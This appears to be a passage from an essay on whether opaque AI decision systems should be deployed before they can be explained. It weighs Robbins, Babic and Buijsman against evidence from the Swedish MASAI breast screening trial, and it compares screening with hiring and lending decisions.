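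Hill is probably too generous about people. Amsterdam's caseworkers, the familiar alternative to the model, wrongly flagged women more often than men. The difference Hill describes is also a reason to test AI systems more thoroughly than people, and testing a system doesn't require explaining it. But the same difference makes an AI system's test results harder to interpret. A doctor who passes an exam can almost certainly do many related things that the exam left out, whereas a network with the same mark may have found a shortcut that works only on the exam.

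### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins thinks that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing.

This still allows many uses of opaque systems. Robbins would let them flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm whether a payment is genuine. He would also let them check emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. One system used for this was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

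Refusing a loan does need an explanation, but Robbins argues that a loan officer can use one to check the system only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she does, the lender can write those considerations into ordinary software and does not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that opaque systems should not make such decisions at all. For loans, this is stricter than the House of Lords Committee's rule, because better explanations would never lift the ban.

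There are good replies to the dilemma. Buijsman pointed out in 2023 that people can often judge reasons they couldn't turn into rules. A passenger can tell whether a driver braked for a good reason without being able to program a car. Babic and colleagues add that people may know which factors should count but not how much weight to give each. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an entrance test, then use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. Recognising a bad reason is also easier than listing all the good ones. A loan officer who saw the postcode bonus could object to it without a complete theory of lending.

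These replies defeat the dilemma, but they offer little support for opaque systems. For example, a law school that knows which two factors to use, but not how to weight them, can let software choose the weights for a readable formula.

Another problem is that missed cases may go unchecked in some uses Robbins considers safe. He would let an opaque system pick out moles that may be cancerous, because a doctor can check the result with a biopsy. But the doctor takes a biopsy only if the system flags the mole. If it wrongly calls a cancer harmless, the patient may go home unchecked. Robbins notes that one such system performed poorly on dark skin. He also mentions a concern that emergency operators may stop suspecting cardiac arrest unless a system raises the alarm. Using a system to detect card fraud is safer in this respect, because customers can find missed fraud on their statements.

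### A justification instead of an explanation

Babic and colleagues would require organisations to justify their systems' decisions instead of explaining them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They imagine John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get a free test. Wanting the test explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

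They argue that tools such as LIME and SHAP fail to supply motivating reasons, and that people need normative reasons anyway. Suppose a system places Tom low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital should be able to justify his place by comparing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of life he might gain with those of other patients. If the system had put 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, the hospital would have to justify that pattern or change it, whatever its cause.

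Their model is the American appeal court, where judges review the reasons a trial judge gave, not her psychology. But the trial judge wrote those reasons herself, whereas somebody else has to write an opaque system's reasons afterwards, and a skilled writer could probably defend many different queues.

Babic and colleagues also accept, in a footnote, that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal court. A bribe is a motivating reason, so this is a large exception. Suppose the system marks patients down for driving a red sports car, like their hypothetical organ-allocation formula. The hospital could give sound medical reasons for Tom's place in the queue without ever learning that his car had moved him down.

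A justification therefore needs a separate check for improper reasons, for example by running Tom's case again with a different car. It also needs evidence. Babic and colleagues say that a system must be reliable as well as justifiable, and that the justification concerns expected benefits and harms. Someone has to measure those benefits and harms, which is far easier for transplants than for many other decisions.

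### Keeping the system out of the final decision

Buijsman proposed in 2026 that organisations use opaque systems only where people can explain the final decision without mentioning the system. Zerilli and colleagues describe an insurance company that does this by letting its system approve claims but never refuse them. The company pays any claim with a high enough score, and an employee examines the rest without help from AI, so a person can explain every refusal.

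The system can still affect who gets refused. Suppose employees wrongly refuse 10% of the valid claims they examine. If the system immediately pays 80% of valid claims from group A but only 50% from group B, employees examine the remaining 20% and 50%. They wrongly refuse 2% of all valid claims from group A and 5% from group B. An employee explains each refusal, but none of the explanations would show that the system caused the gap. The company would need to audit outcomes to find it.

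The design also works only where approving one person doesn't mean rejecting another. An insurer can pay every valid claim, but an employer with one vacancy rejects everyone else by choosing one person. Anna's lender could use the design if it has enough money to lend. A network could approve the safest applicants, and a loan officer could apply the points formula to the others, including Anna. The network would sometimes approve people who can't repay, which is bad for them as well as the lender, but the lender would find out about these mistakes.

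Another of Buijsman's examples is a system that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it fully. But nobody can explain why the system failed to suggest a test that would have caught the disease. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain good at choosing tests, but this may be difficult if software chooses for them every day.

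Buijsman's remaining example is breast screening in which an AI system and a radiologist read each scan independently. Buijsman says a woman was sent for further tests if either one flagged her scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the study he cites, scans flagged by the system first went to a consensus conference. Doctors could therefore explain why they had recalled a woman, but not why the system had missed a cancer.

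Suppose one radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers. Of the other 30, a second radiologist would find 15 and an AI system would find 20. Replacing the second radiologist with the system raises the total from 85 to 90. But the second radiologist might have found some of the 10 cancers that are still missed, and nobody could tell the women with those cancers why the system missed them.

Buijsman's proposal can therefore prevent unexplained refusals but not unexplained misses. He accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system if it leads to better results despite these problems. Researchers have measured the results for breast screening.

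### The cost of waiting in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system, Transpara, is a deep neural network that scores each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial did not follow Buijsman's recommendation to keep human and machine apart.

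*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The table converts both papers' results into rates per 100,000 women. Invasive cancers, unlike in situ cancers, have spread into the surrounding tissue.

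| Per 100,000 women | AI support | Double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 637 | 496 | +142 |
| Invasive cancers among these | 509 | 410 | +99 |
| In situ cancers among these | 128 | 85 | +43 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1,455 | 1,447 | +9 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 | −21 |
| Readings by radiologists | 115,000 | 207,000 | −92,000 |

(The differences come from the unrounded figures.)

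With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial is consistent with anything from about 45 to 250 extra cancers detected per 100,000 women. The fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the true effect might be anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

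The extra 142 cancers also overstate the benefit. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, so treating them can only do harm. Doctors can't tell which women are affected by this overdiagnosis. If half of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the gain would be 71. A stricter count excludes non-invasive cancers and the luminal A type, which tends to grow slowly. By that count, the AI group had 21 more cancers, or about 40 more per 100,000 women.

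*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, is more optimistic. It considers the extra cancers a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm are often small and contained too.

The interval cancers are another reason for caution. If all 142 extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, earlier detection should have cut interval cancers by about that many, but they fell by only 21. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later or not at all. Overdiagnosis could also have contributed to the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, including overdiagnosed ones.

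Interval cancers are also hard to reduce, because many do not result from radiologists' mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists still saw no sign of cancer.

A screening programme that waits for explanations might therefore miss the chance to find between 40 and 140 cancers earlier for every 100,000 women it screens. It would also need about 92,000 more readings from radiologists, who are in short supply according to Lund University. The trial did not measure deaths, so we don't yet know how many lives earlier detection would save. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI support also raised detection in a non-randomised German study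 of 463,094 women, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000.

Some women may still be worse off with AI support. In the comparison of two versions of a scoring system, the older one gave a score below 10 to about 13% of the cancers found by screening. Under the trial's rules, only one radiologist would have read those scans. If that radiologist missed a cancer, the woman could not find out why the system had given her a low score. But no woman knows beforehand whether this will happen to her, so she has good reason to prefer the method that finds more cancers overall, unless she belongs to a group that can expect worse results. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density, but a problem in a smaller group may not show up in a trial's overall results.

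Radiologists still read every scan in the trial, so it doesn't show that hospitals could safely do without them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and makes a similar distinction. It finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act on their own, but not for medical AI in general.

### Hiring, where the truth rarely comes out

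Hiring mistakes often stay hidden, unlike cancers, which usually come to light eventually. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, points out that nobody can verify that an applicant was the best candidate. Even if the new employee does well, a rejected applicant might have done better. An employer that hires 5 of 200 applicants learns how those 5 perform but not how the other 195 would have performed.

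Researchers could still run a trial in which they randomly assign some vacancies to an AI system and others to recruiters, then compare the people hired. This might show which method chose better employees on average, if everyone agreed on how to measure good work. But managers' ratings may reflect the same prejudices as past hiring decisions. The trial also couldn't show whether the system had rejected any particular person for a bad reason.

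Robbins argues that in such cases, people need to judge the considerations behind a decision because they can't judge the result. He compares a post-hoc explanation to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He recommends avoiding opaque systems wherever people need to understand the reasons.

Recruiters have hidden reasons too, so the double-standard objection has some force here. But an employer can ask recruiters to agree on criteria in advance, score every applicant against them and defend their scores to one another. This gives a rejected applicant something specific to challenge, though it doesn't remove prejudice.

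Lending falls between screening and hiring. A lender learns whether its customers repay but not whether the people it refused would have done so. It can find out by lending to a few of them at random, whereas an employer with one vacancy can't test rejected applicants this way. If a lender would otherwise refuse 10,000 people a year and lends to a random 2% of them, it could estimate the group's repayment rate to within about 6 percentage points from those 200 loans.

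### What the disagreement turns on

People who disagree about waiting often have different decisions in mind. Four features of a decision account for much of the disagreement.

| Decision | Does the truth come out? | Can people undo a mistake? | Is there a readable alternative? | Does the person need to object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a card payment | Usually | Yes, quickly | Possibly | Rarely |
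| Reading a mammogram | Usually, within years | Often not | Not a fully readable model | Rarely at the time |
| Refusing a loan | Only for approved applicants | Usually, after a delay | Usually | Yes |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Rarely | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Yes, agreed criteria | Yes |

London's position depends on being able to find out whether decisions were right, because a track record is a safeguard only if someone can compile one. Babic and colleagues face the same problem. A hospital can use survival figures to defend how it ranks patients for kidneys, but an employer has no comparable figures for the applicants it rejected.

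Whether the risk of permanent mistakes justifies waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. Two radiologists also miss cancers, and the women whose cancers they miss can't get the lost time back either. The possibility of permanent harm is a good reason to run a trial before using a system widely. When mistakes are easy to undo, as with a locked bank card, an organisation can safely learn more from ordinary use.

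Delaying the deployment of an opaque model does little harm where a readable model performs almost as well, which is often true for loan decisions but not for reading mammograms.

People still need a way to object when a system's average results are good. Anna might accept that a network is right about 90% of applicants and still want to show that it is wrong about her. The lender could meet much of this need by letting her correct her file, rerunning the network and having a person consider her case. A woman with a clear mammogram, by contrast, has no refusal to contest, and above all she needs the reading to be right.

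Premise 4 is false for breast screening as the Swedish researchers ran it, because the trial and the radiologists together were a good enough safeguard. The premise is much more plausible for a system that ranks job applicants. No trial can show whom the system wrongly rejected, the people it rejects need reasons they can challenge, and the employer can set criteria and score applicants against them while it waits to deploy the system.
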